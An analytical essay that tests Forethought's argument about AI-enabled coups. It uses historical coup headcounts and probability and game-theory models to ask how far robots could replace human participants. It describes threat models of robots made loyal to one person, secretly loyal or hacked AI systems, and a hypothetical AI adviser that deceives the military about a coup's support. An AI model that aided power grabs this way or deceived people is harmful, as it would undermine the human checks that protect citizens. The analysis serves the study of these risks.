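# Physical tasks in a seizure of power that robots cannot yet perform

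## What a coup needs people to do, and why AI might replace them

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove those who govern. Its leaders have always needed other people to arrest the president, guard the ministry doors and turn cars back at the bridge, and any of those people can refuse the order or report it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that artificial intelligence could end this dependence. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do work that would otherwise need human supporters. Software in a data centre can take over planning and propaganda, but guarding a door or blocking a bridge still takes a person or a robot. As long as only people can do these jobs, this physical bottleneck limits how small a conspiracy can be.

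Scholars disagree about exactly what counts as a coup. After comparing fourteen earlier studies, Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defined a coup as an illegal, visible attempt to unseat the chief executive by soldiers or other elites "within the state apparatus". Under this definition, a revolt by Nepalese police over bad rations was a mutiny, since nobody challenged the prime minister. Tanzania's army removed Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979, but that was an invasion. The Iranian coup of 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, even if it probably needed the CIA's help. A coup need not be violent, and most attempts are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed by this standard because they deposed Gorbachev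 for only three days. The threshold is also useful for judging machines, since a robot that can hold a corridor for an hour has done very little of the job.

In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office seizes power that the law does not give him. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 that took place between 1950 and 2022, counting only rapid and illegal power grabs. Davidson uses the term more loosely. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, he described a process that may take years, in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature until no checks on his power remain, and he gave Venezuela as the best example. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, list several rival names for such power grabs and find little agreement on the concept. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 self-coups from their coup data,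 so statistics based on that data describe attempts to oust presidents and are a poor guide to how presidents seize power from parliaments. A leader in office also starts with guards and a chain of command that already obey him, and he does not need to take his own office by force.

### Who takes part

The plotters are the people who plan the coup and commit to it beforehand. Albrecht, a political scientist at the University of Alabama, finds that plotters at the top of the military hierarchy succeed far more often than those in its lower and middle ranks. Civilians can also start a coup, but they soon need soldiers. The Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia attempted one in 1962. According to Powell and Thyne, he failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

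Loyalists are the guards, soldiers and officials who defend the existing government against the plotters. Rulers often organise them for this purpose. Neu (2021) describes dictators who favour other forces, such as a presidential guard, over the regular army and use those forces to gather information on possible coups and resist actual ones.

At the start of a coup, most of the armed forces usually support neither side. These units and officials wait to see who is winning before they choose. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues, according to a War on the Rocks review of his book on coups, that people may join a side they dislike if they believe most of their peers will do the same.

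The public can help a coup succeed or fail. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug* describes how a coalition of civil society groups in Niger brought its members onto the streets to support the July 2023 coup, in larger numbers than the earlier protests for the deposed president. Davidson told Filan that after a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers ended up handing power back to a more democratic government.

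### Four physical tasks and a signal

In the coup without AI that Davidson described to Filan, a senior general orders battalions to seize important buildings, intimidates likely opponents and declares victory over the radio. People then notice that no one is resisting, which makes the claim more credible. Such a coup involves four kinds of physical work.

Plotters try to detain leaders because it helps them win. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader significantly raised the likelihood of success. Detention takes more than the ability to hurt someone, because the captors have to find a particular person, restrain him, move him and keep him alive, probably while his guards resist.

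Holding a building after entering it mostly means keeping posts covered. A post is a place that someone or something must watch without a break, so when a soldier leaves one to sleep, another soldier has to take over.

Running a checkpoint mostly involves dealing with strangers. A guard stops each car, looks inside, reads the driver's papers, asks a question and decides whether to let the driver through. The driver may be an ambulance driver or a loyalist colonel.

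People are most likely to refuse publicly when the task is controlling crowds. Davidson did not think plotters necessarily have to shoot protesters, and pointed out that coups often involve no bloodshed. But if people protest, somebody has to confront them, and soldiers do not want to kill civilians of their own country.

The same soldiers also perform a fifth function. Their presence shows that the armed forces consent to the coup, so people who are undecided conclude that the outcome is settled. A machine could conceivably hold a gate without showing this consent, because its presence proves only that somebody controls it.

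### What each extra participant costs

A trusted participant is a person whose cooperation the plotters need and who could refuse, defect or inform. Each recruit adds labor but also another way for the plot to fail. A simple model shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows. Suppose each participant has the same chance *p* of informing the authorities before the coup, and each decides independently of the others. The probability that all *n* people keep the secret is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is about 90% for ten people, just under 50% for 69 and about 37% for a hundred.

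| People who know | Each informs with chance 0.1% | Each informs with chance 1% | Each informs with chance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |

The 1% is an illustration, and it would be hard to replace it with a measured rate because known plots are a poor sample of all plots. A plot that its members quietly abandon may leave no record. The coup dataset maintained by the Cline Center for Advanced Social Research at the University of Illinois, which held 1,161 events in a February 2026 edition, has a separate category for what its coders have described as thwarted conspiracies. Powell and Thyne left plots and rumours out of their data because large news outlets often miss them and governments have reasons to invent them. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged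 plot, and it remains unclear whether anyone would have attempted it.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. People in one regiment tend to share grievances and loyalties, so they are more likely than the formula implies to all keep quiet, or to include several informers. For the same average *p*, that makes the secret safer than the table suggests. But plotters presumably recruit the people they trust most first, so *p* is higher for later recruits. The risk also grows with time. If the 1% is a weekly risk, ten people who wait four weeks keep the secret with a probability of about 67%. And a ruler who pays rival agencies to hunt for plots, as in Neu's account, is trying to raise *p* for everybody.

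The formula covers only people who know about the coup in advance. A private who learns of it when his lieutenant gives the order has had no chance to leak it, but he can still refuse to get out of the truck. If enough others refuse with him, the coup fails even though the plotters kept it secret until that morning.

### The argument that robots would remove the check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators rely on others. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so power is spread among people who may balk at an illegal or unethical order. Forethought calls this reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history. The check is strong in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. As a result, military coups and even coup attempts are rare there.

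Human soldiers have loyalties of their own, but designers could make military robots obey one person. In his conversation with Filan, Davidson gave the example of a US president who wanted military help with an executive coup. The president would be asking a great deal of people who are loyal to the Constitution. But Davidson suggested that, under current law, it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the commander in chief. A single person might then carry out a coup with no human support.

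The check would still be missing after the coup. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a government needs the people who stop working. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, the soldiers in Davidson's Ghanaian case have much less reason to hand power back. A ruler could eventually discard even the supporters who helped him take power.

Forethought describes four ways someone could gain command of such machines. The armed forces might openly build them to obey one leader, a developer might give them a secret loyalty, an attacker might hack them, or someone with a large technical lead might build a robot force in secret. The first three require the state to have already deployed autonomous military systems widely. Building a private army today takes many people a long time, so somebody notices. Automated design and manufacture would remove the need for those people, making the force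 easier to keep secret.

Armies may be cautious buyers, and lawmakers and officers may insist on machines that obey the law. The three authors accept that there would be caution and scrutiny, but they argue that competition between militaries will drive adoption anyway, that a war scare could rush it, and that it is hard to specify what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. They also propose safeguards, such as spreading control of military AI over several people. No country has yet had to decide whom an army of robots should obey, so this part of the case rests on reasoning about incentives and on invented scenarios. It is much less secure than the claim that past coups needed willing soldiers.

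The argument also assumes technology that did not exist when Forethought published it in April 2025, as the paper acknowledges. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and that can run robots able to "fully replace human soldiers and manual labourers". The paper notes that many researchers and industry leaders find AI beyond human experts plausible within five or ten years, and that others disagree. It also cites an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after production scales up. That estimate doesn't show that robots can do the work, and the paper concedes that they need significant technological progress before they match people at all tasks.

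Expert-level software and soldier-level robots may not arrive at the same time, and the physical bottleneck matters most if the software comes first. In one such scenario from Forethought, a few officers use a trusted AI adviser to convince the rest of the military that a coup already has broad support, and then a cadre of people secures the government buildings. The AI does the deceiving and perhaps reduces the number of people who must know the plan, but it does not replace that cadre.

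### Teleoperated, supervised and autonomous machines

Whether a robot removes the need for a trusted participant depends on who, if anyone, steers it. This is true of both drones (uncrewed aircraft) and ground robots (uncrewed vehicles or legged machines that work on land or indoors). A person steers a teleoperated machine from a distance over a communications link. A supervised machine does parts of a task by itself while a person watches, approves certain steps and takes over when it gets stuck. An autonomous machine does the task without anyone steering it.

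Only the last kind fully fits Forethought's argument. Forethought uses "fully autonomous" only for military systems able to control robots and drones that completely replace human soldiers. It describes today's military AI as following instructions, with human operators responsible for staying within the law.

A teleoperated robot still needs a human operator, though he can work far from the scene. This has some value to a plotter, because the crowd cannot reach the operator and his superiors can put him in a room with other operators and watch them all. But he can see through the camera what he is doing and to whom, and he can stop operating the robot. He also depends on a link that somebody else may be able to cut. Whether distance makes a person more willing to obey a bad order is a separate question, and the answer would affect *p* but not *n*.

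The chance of keeping a plot secret depends partly on how many machines each person can supervise. With sixty machines at sixty posts, and the same invented 1% chance that any one person talks, the probability that sixty operators with one machine each all stay silent is about 55%. If one supervisor can handle ten machines, only six people are needed and the probability rises to 94%. Covering the posts at night takes three shifts, which lowers the probability to 16% for 180 operators and 83% for eighteen supervisors. A lone commander of autonomous machines would not depend on any operator's silence, but none of these figures includes the technicians needed when machines break down.

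A machine can also operate at different levels for different parts of a job. A patrol robot may find its own way round a building but call a guard whenever it meets somebody. It has automated the walking, but the job still needs the guard as a trusted participant.

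## How many soldiers past coups used

The fewer soldiers a coup needs, the fewer people machines would have to replace. In a Forethought paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that coups have succeeded "with just a few battalions" where those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. They infer that a plotter might need to command only a fraction of an automated military. A battalion usually has 300 to 1,000 soldiers, so a few battalions would mean 1,000 to 2,000 people, perhaps 3,000.

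Armies, courts and historians have published enough figures to test part of that claim. In Spain in 1981 and in Turkey in 2016, the soldiers who acted made up a tiny part of the armed forces, and both attempts failed.

### Spain, February 1981

A few minutes after 6:20 p.m. on 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero burst into the Spanish Congress of Deputies with some 200 armed members of the Civil Guard, a police force with military ranks, and fired into the ceiling. The deputies were voting on whether Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo should become prime minister. *Everyone freeze!* (2026), a retrospective in the Catalan newspaper Ara, reports that several guards held back the acting deputy prime minister, Manuel Gutiérrez Mellado, by force when he stood up to confront them. It also reports that the guards ordered the television crews to stop recording, but the crews pointed their cameras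 at the ceiling and carried on. Martinez-Soler (1982), in *Spanish court gets tough -- with coup ringleaders*, reported that the guards held the government and the deputies hostage for 18 hours.

They also had to decide whom to let go. Anna Balletbó, a deputy who was pregnant with twins, convinced the plotters to release her, but a young guard blocked her way out. She persuaded him to let her through, which helped her alert the king. Ara credits her as the first civilian to tell him that a coup was under way.

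A much larger force came out in Valencia, where Jaime Milans del Bosch, the captain general commanding the military region, sent some 2,000 troops (nearer 1,800 in other accounts) and about fifty vehicles into the streets. Nobody died in either city. The headcounts are a poor guide to how hard each job was, because the smaller group had to control captives, while the larger one occupied streets where it met no armed resistance.

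King Juan Carlos said on television at 1:45 a.m. that he had ordered the civil authorities and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to maintain constitutional order. The soldiers in Valencia stayed out after the speech, until the king asked Milans to withdraw the tanks. Tejero surrendered later that day on the condition that the lower-ranking guards, many of whom left through a window, would not stand trial.

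According to Ara, most of the guards claimed that they had only obeyed orders. If that is true, few of them knew of the plot in advance, but guards who did know would also have had reason to say this afterwards.

### Turkey, July 2016

Turkey has the most detailed official count of soldiers in a coup attempt. Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella (2016) report in *Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* that army and gendarmerie units seized an airport, the headquarters of the General Staff, major bridges across the Bosphorus and other positions in Istanbul and Ankara shortly before midnight on 15 July 2016. Parts of the air force bombed government buildings, including the presidential palace. According to a timeline from the Turkish Consulate General in Jeddah, pro-coup soldiers also took the chief of the General Staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage.

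Gursoy, who has written on the reform of Turkey's security sector, considers the attempt in many respects the first of its kind in the country's history. The plotters detained their own commanders and fought their comrades with firearms. They also occupied a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. The attempt had failed by the end of 16 July. NDTV's *Turkish military says coup plotting soldiers account for 1.5 per cent* reports at least 246 deaths and more than 2,000 injuries.

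On 27 July the General Staff announced that 8,651 soldiers had taken part. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported that the armed forces' staff records for that month listed 570,111 people, so about 1.5% of the force participated. The participants used 35 aircraft, 37 helicopters, 246 armoured vehicles and three ships.

Daily Sabah (2016) reported that the 8,651 included 1,676 conscripts and 1,214 cadets, together a third of the total, leaving 5,761 other personnel. Many of the conscripts and cadets were presumably just following orders, although the General Staff described the attempt as the work of terrorists in military uniform. The number of people who knew about the plot beforehand was therefore probably well below 8,651, but a headcount from the night itself cannot show how far below.

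News outlets reported this announcement differently. Bianet wrote that 3,992 of the plotters carried light arms, which would mean that fewer than half were armed with one. Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt* gave 3,992 as the number of weapons the soldiers used. Both outlets reported 74 tanks, but NDTV reported 37, probably by mistake, since 37 was also the number of helicopters. The Turkish Embassy in Washington's *Facts on the July 15th Coup Attempt* (2016) gave another official total of 9,194 "coup plotters" as of 21 July, 543 more than the 8,651 the General Staff counted six days later. The embassy may have included people who were not soldiers.

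### Benin and Madagascar, 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin attacked the homes of President Patrice Talon and senior military officials in Cotonou, then announced on state television that they had removed him. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) reports that loyalist forces regained control the same day, with Nigerian air support and French intelligence assistance. The plotters had also taken hostages. DW reports that two of the hostages regained their freedom in Tchaourou, more than 350 kilometres from Cotonou, and that the army surrounded a base at Togbin and launched airstrikes. The apparent leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, escaped. He had once served in the president's protection detail.

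The available figures for the foiled coup attempt in Benin count people seen on screen or taken into custody, not all the soldiers who took part. Africanews (2025) counted eight soldiers in the broadcast, and the government had arrested at least 14 people by the next day. Later that month, a court sent around 30 people, most of them soldiers, to pre-trial detention, according to Vanguard's *Benin jails around 30 people, mostly soldiers, over foiled coup attempt* (2025). The authorities were still looking for suspects more than seven months later, when they circulated their wanted list again on 21 July 2026 and offered a reward, according to Tognon's *Bénin : la traque des suspects du putsch manqué se poursuit* (2026).

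Talon said that "no significant segment of the army joined". In AFP's *Benin president says bulk of military not behind failed coup* (2025), he also said that the leaders had recruited young trainee soldiers. The Turkish count also included cadets. Trainees may be easier to command than experienced soldiers, although Talon had just survived a coup and had reason to portray the rebels as few and inexperienced.

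Madagascar's coup two months earlier succeeded with very little that looked like a military operation. Protests over power cuts and water shortages began in late September 2025. On 11 October, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT left their barracks and joined the protesters. Shepparton News described a local video of dozens of soldiers escorting thousands of people into the capital's May 13 Square, which the authorities had kept off limits. According to DW, the armed forces minister endorsed the mutineers' choice of a new army chief the next day. On 14 October, CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the unit had taken power. International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) records that he suspended the constitution and several institutions, including the Senate.

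ADF Magazine's *Madagascar faces uncertain future under military rule* (2026) calls CAPSAT an elite unit, but The Standard's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* describes it as mainly responsible for administration, personnel and logistics. The Standard's article also says that the unit's 2009 mutiny helped bring to power the same president it removed in 2025. The video shows only the dozens of soldiers who were on camera, so it does not give a total for the unit, let alone for everyone in the army who helped.

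### The cases side by side

In the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the Soviet officials who had deposed Gorbachev confronted Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, gives no troop count for Moscow but reports Singh's view that the plotters had far more power than Yeltsin's loyalists. The review also describes a revolt in Tokyo in February 1936, in which lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers, killed political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre.

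| Attempt | Troops that acted | Whole force | Kinds of task | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, February 1981 | About 200 civil guards in Madrid; 1,800 to 2,000 soldiers in Valencia | Hundreds of thousands | Holding parliament and its members; occupying streets | 18 hours in parliament | Failed |
| Turkey, July 2016 | 8,651 by the army's count | 570,111 | Seizing bridges, an airport and headquarters; detaining commanders; airstrikes; occupying a television station | One night | Failed |
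| Benin, December 2025 | No total; eight on television, about 30 people later in custody | More than 3,000 | Attacking residences; taking hostages; making a broadcast | Less than a day | Failed |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | No total; dozens on video | No figure | Escorting protesters; choosing an army chief; announcing the takeover | Three days from mutiny to takeover | Succeeded; soldiers still ruled in February 2026 |
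| Moscow, August 1991 | No figure | Millions | Deposing Gorbachev; preparing an attack on parliament | Three days | Failed |
| Tokyo, February 1936 | More than 1,000 | No figure | Killing leaders; occupying the city centre | Four days | Failed |

The Spanish and Soviet totals are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The Beninese figure is a minimum, based on an officer's testimony that he once commanded 3,000 men in the north of the country. Turkey is the only case where the armed forces supplied both numbers needed to calculate the share of soldiers who took part. In Spain that share was probably below 1%, counting both cities.

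### Soldiers who acted and soldiers who stayed out

By the official count, 1.5% of the Turkish armed forces took part in the coup. The other 98.5% included soldiers who fought against it, soldiers who were asleep or hundreds of kilometres away, and perhaps some who waited to see whether it would succeed.

Prosecutors in Benin charged one such officer, a lieutenant colonel, with glorifying a crime against state security because he wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" to Tigri in a WhatsApp group on the morning of the coup. According to Benin Web TV (2026), he told the court that he noticed suspicious movements early that day and telephoned two generals, neither of whom answered. He said he then saw an armoured vehicle in his street and concluded that the coup had succeeded. He also said that he and Tigri were on terrible terms, and that he sent the message at about nine o'clock because he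 feared for his life.

Benin Web TV's *CRIET* (2026), a report on a later hearing, adds that Tigri had asked the officer for reinforcements, and that the officer dismissed the request as a diversion. He pleaded not guilty and said he would have alerted his superiors had he known of the plot. As a defendant, he had reason to describe himself as frightened and neutral. But if his story is accurate, an officer who disliked the coup's leader and gave him no troops was still ready, for an hour or two, to accept him as president. A count of participants would omit this officer, even though he did not obstruct the coup.

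In Tokyo, about a thousand men occupied the city centre for days while a much larger army hesitated. Orbach writes that the army's senior leadership was divided on the first day, and that some undecided officers seemed ready to join the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Senior generals still took three days to do it, because they wanted to avoid a battle in the middle of the capital, and the rebels' soldiers began to desert.

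According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the high-level officers supported the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow. The plotters formally commanded enormous forces, but they became almost certain that their troops would not obey. At the last moment they called off the attack on the parliament building, where crowds had gathered to protect Yeltsin. A count of the soldiers in Moscow that week would therefore include many whom the plotters did not expect to act.

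A small number of soldiers can also stop a coup. Singh describes a 1967 attempt in Ghana that nearly succeeded while senior officers held back from opposing it. It failed when the plotters ran into mid-level officers loyal to the government, who arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, thinks the episode counts against Singh's theory, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than the plotters' control of information.

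### Testing the claim about a few battalions

Forethought is probably right that such coups have happened. Rabinowitz writes that coups generally succeed with relatively little force, and Singh's interviews with officers suggest this is partly because officers do not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Madagascar seems to fit too, though the only evidence is a video and a colonel's announcement.

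Some coups may need even less visible force. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* points out that Thailand's army used no tanks in its coup of May 2014, and argues that soldiers could carry out a coup without any physical force. Its other examples include a commentary that the Turkish army posted on its website in 2007 and a television interview in which the head of Britain's armed forces criticised the leader of the opposition, but neither would count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition.

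Three failed coups make it hard to assume that a few battalions are enough. The Spanish plotters had about that many people across both cities, the Tokyo rebels had at least one battalion's worth, and the Turkish plotters had more than eight, plus fighter jets. The Institute for Advanced Study puts the success rate of coups in the 1970s, when they were most frequent, at roughly fifty percent. Without troop numbers for a large sample of both successes and failures, nobody can say whether larger forces win more often, or how often a force of a given size wins.

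The argument therefore depends mostly on Forethought's condition that the battalions could prevent others from intervening. Plotters might do this in quite different ways, such as blocking a rival unit's road, holding its commander captive or persuading him that the fight is already over. In Madagascar a minister publicly accepted the mutineers' choice of army chief within a day, and there is no sign that the mutineers had to fight the rest of the army for it. Forethought's sentence describes armies in which human officers decided to stand aside. Anyone who infers from it that a fraction of an automated military would be enough must assume that the remaining human units would stand aside for machines too, or that the machines could defeat them, and the historical headcounts support neither assumption.

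### Where the numbers come from

The best figures come from failed coups, because a surviving government can count weapons, question prisoners and hold trials. After a successful coup, the people who could order an inquiry are usually those who carried out the coup. This makes Forethought's claim harder to test, because it is about successful coups.

Trials also leave out most of the participants, so the number of convictions is a poor estimate of a coup's size. Spain's military court prosecuted 33 people, roughly one in sixty, or fewer, of those who had acted in Madrid and Valencia. It convicted 22 and acquitted 11. The surrender terms had already protected the lower ranks. Tejero and Milans each received 30 years, though Ara's *If we condemn them all we are left without an army* reports that Tejero was paroled in 1996 after 13 years in prison.

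An army also has an interest in how many rebels it reports in its own ranks. A share of 1.5% allowed the Turkish General Staff to present the institution as loyal, just as Talon's remark protected the reputation of Benin's army. The definition of a participant could instead raise the figure, since a staff officer can count a cadet on a bus the same way as the colonel who sent him. None of this means that the figure of 8,651 is false, but the General Staff chose what to count, and plotters who had won would probably have chosen differently.

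Large datasets could in principle correct for the peculiarities of single cases. Singh's dataset covers 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, explains that the dataset includes all known military attempts in that period, successful or not, and that Singh compares them with economic, political and military factors. However, Singh's statistical case about what makes coups succeed rests only on the rank of their leaders and the outcomes of earlier coups in the same country, not on how many soldiers took part or what they did.

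That gap affects the central dispute over the book. Like Albrecht, Singh finds that coups by senior officers succeed more often, and he takes this as evidence that generals are better at convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. Sutton objects that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. A general can usually order out more troops than a captain, so both explanations predict the same correlation. Separating them would require comparing generals and captains who had similar numbers of soldiers, which data on rank alone do not allow.

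The sample has other limits. Orbach calls its start and end dates arbitrary and complains that they exclude the European, Chinese and Japanese coups before 1950, including the Tokyo revolt. The dataset ends in 2000, so it also omits the Turkish, Beninese and Malagasy cases. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana. He learned a good deal from interviews there about how officers chose sides, but he had no comparable interviews from a large army in a rich democracy.

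Few datasets record the physical tasks in a coup. Matthews's study is a partial exception because it recorded whether the plotters captured the leader, but that doesn't show how many people the capture required or how many others had to guard the doors.

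## What visible soldiers tell the rest of the army

The plotters in Spain and Turkey had far too few troops to defeat the rest of the army. Naunihal Singh argues that plotters usually do not need to win such a fight, because a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on which side he expects the other officers to pick, so he tries to work out which side that will be.

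Singh rejects two older views of coups. Edward Luttwak's coup handbook treats them as battles, which the stronger and more skilful side tends to win. Other scholars treat them as violent elections, in which soldiers support the side they agree with. A historian of Nazi Germany once told Orbach that the 1944 plot against Hitler was a ballot held only among the generals. Singh objects to the battle view because both factions belong to the same country and want to govern it afterwards. A faction that starts to lose usually surrenders or flees.

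According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh models this with the battle of the sexes, a standard game in which two people disagree about where to spend the evening but would both rather go together than alone. Two officers who disagree about the president are in a similar position if each fears a firefight more than he dislikes the other's choice. If both back the same side, whether the president or the coup, neither has a reason to switch. As Davidson explained to Filan, soldiers may keep serving a government that nearly all of them hate because each expects the others to arrest anyone who stops.

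### Evidence from Ghana

*A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016) counts ten coups or attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Singh drew on hundreds of hours of interviews for his case studies there, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Most of the officers told him that they sided with the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

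Thirty years before Singh's book, Odjidja, a former director of Ghana's military intelligence, described much the same behaviour in *The military-servants or masters?* (1984). He wrote that troops outside the capital took the capture of the radio and television station as a sign that the coup had succeeded. Nobody wanted to be left out, so soldiers joined the coup, and resistance collapsed within a day. Odjidja thought soldiers had little reason to resist, because they did not regard other soldiers as their enemy and expected at worst a spell in detention if they surrendered early. This is one officer's judgement, and he was angry with his own army, but he knew the people involved.

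He also gave a counterexample from Kenya, where rebel airmen seized the radio station in 1982 and announced a takeover, but other units fought their way in and crushed the coup within hours. Plotters in Ghana also failed in 1983 despite capturing the state broadcaster (GhanaWeb, *Why soldiers failed to overthrow J.J. Rawlings in 1983 despite capturing GBC*, 2024).

Singh thinks a message persuades people partly because of who is willing to deliver it. In a radio interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* shortly after the Turkish attempt, he said that when a general shows his face, people assume he would take that risk only if he expected to win. The Turkish plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement instead. In Spain, King Juan Carlos wore his military uniform and all his medals for his televised speech. Singh added that a parliament building has no tactical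 value, and that holding it is more like swapping one side's flag for the other's.

A signal like this has to be public to work. A lieutenant who privately learns that the coup is winning still doesn't know what the captain down the road has heard. If both can see the same column of soldiers, and each knows that the other can see it, they have what game theorists call common knowledge. Davidson told Filan that plotters have created it by telling senior commanders in a single room that everyone there has already agreed, then letting them notice that nobody objects.

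### When an officer joins

The officer's choice depends on four payoffs. If he joins the coup, he gains *a* (perhaps a promotion) if it succeeds and loses *b* (perhaps his life) if it fails. If he stays loyal, he gains *c* if the coup fails and loses *d* if it succeeds. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Coup wins | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | gains *a* = 2 | loses *b* = 8 |
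| Officer stays loyal | loses *d* = 4 | gains *c* = 2 |

Let *p* be the probability he gives to the coup's success. Joining is worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average, and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*)*c* − *pd*. Joining is better when *p*(*a* + *d*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), which rearranges to

*p* > (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 10/16, or 0.625. The officer has to think the coup clearly more likely to succeed than fail, because the loss from joining a failed coup is so large.

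*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a simpler version of this choice in which people who stay out neither gain nor lose anything. Setting *c* and *d* to zero raises the threshold to 0.8, so an officer needs much better odds before he joins if the plotters won't punish him for staying out. Threatening to punish loyalists lowers the threshold, and so do lenient penalties for failed plotters. The soldiers in Odjidja's account expected only detention if they lost, so their *b* was small, which may be one reason they switched sides so readily.

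### Soldiers and robots as evidence

Suppose the officer first gives the coup a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees something in the street. He should multiply his odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often people see such a thing in coups that succeed than in coups that fail.

In the first version of this invented example, he sees soldiers from several units at the bridges and ministries. If this happens in 80% of coups that win and 10% of coups that fail, the ratio is 8. The odds he gives the coup of winning become 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, and he joins. In the second version, he sees robots that all obey one person. If this happens in 60% of winning coups and 20% of failing ones, the ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43, and he stays loyal.

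| His estimate beforehand | After seeing soldiers | After seeing robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47%, stays loyal | 25%, stays loyal |
| 20% | 67%, joins | 43%, stays loyal |
| 40% | 84%, joins | 67%, joins |

The ratios differ because soldiers are evidence of what other people have decided. Each unit in the street has a commander who has chosen to risk punishment, and soldiers who have at least not refused. If three commanders decide independently, and each decision has a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. A thousand robots under one person's command reflect only that person's decision, and so would two thousand. The officer should take the robots seriously, but they don't show him whether his colleagues have consented.

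Soldiers are weaker evidence than this if their commanders act together or if the men do not know what they are doing, as was presumably true of many of the Turkish conscripts and cadets. Robots can also be stronger evidence in some armies. If everyone knows that several officers must approve before the machines leave their base, machines in the street suggest that those officers approved or that someone bypassed the rule.

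An officer might even take robots as a bad sign for the plotters. Singh told On the Media that the more violence plotters use, the weaker their position, because strong plotters can take power almost silently. By the same reasoning, an officer could suspect that a general who sends machines to hold a bridge asked his soldiers first and they refused. If robots were twice as common in failed coups as in successful ones, an officer who gave the coup a 20% chance of success would lower that to 11% after seeing them. No army has seen a coup of this kind, so the actual ratio is unknown.

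Robots, with a ratio of 3, are enough to persuade an officer whose initial estimate is above about 36%, while soldiers, with a ratio of 8, can persuade one whose estimate is above about 17%. This favours a president attempting an executive coup, because people already expect him to stay in charge. An officer who gives him an even chance would raise that estimate to 75% on seeing robots and go along with him. Officers would give an unknown colonel a much lower chance to begin with, so he needs soldiers more.

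### When force makes consent irrelevant

One reply is that a large enough robot force could win whatever the rest of the army thinks. Baker and colleagues offer a way to describe how large it would have to be. They measure a government's strength by the share of potential participants who would have to join a coup for it to succeed. If that share is zero or less, the coup succeeds even if nobody joins, and if it is above one, the coup fails even if everybody joins. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join, which depends on what they expect each other to do.

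Robots that do part of the fighting reduce the share of people the plotters need, and may change officers' minds well before that share reaches zero. Baker and colleagues examine the case in which everyone can judge the government's strength almost exactly. In that case, the officer on the borderline has no idea how many others will join, so every share from none to all seems equally likely to him. If the coup needs 37.5% of the army, he gives it a 62.5% chance of success, the threshold in the example above. The coup therefore succeeds if it needs 37.5% or less.

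A government that falls only if half the army joins a coup would survive, because half is too much to expect. If robots could do the work of an eighth of the army, the requirement would drop to 37.5%, and the officers would join. Robots would have to do the work of half the army to make the officers' consent irrelevant. This seriously qualifies the claim that robots are a poor signal, but it assumes that everyone knows what the machines can do, and few officers would know that about a weapon never before used in a coup. The theory itself is also uncertain, and Baker and colleagues note that laboratory experiments have given its predictions only limited support.

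For consent to be irrelevant, the robots would have to defeat or contain every loyalist unit that could reach them, and keep doing so until the remaining units gave up. They would also have to deter foreign forces like the Nigerian aircraft that helped defeat the coup in Benin.

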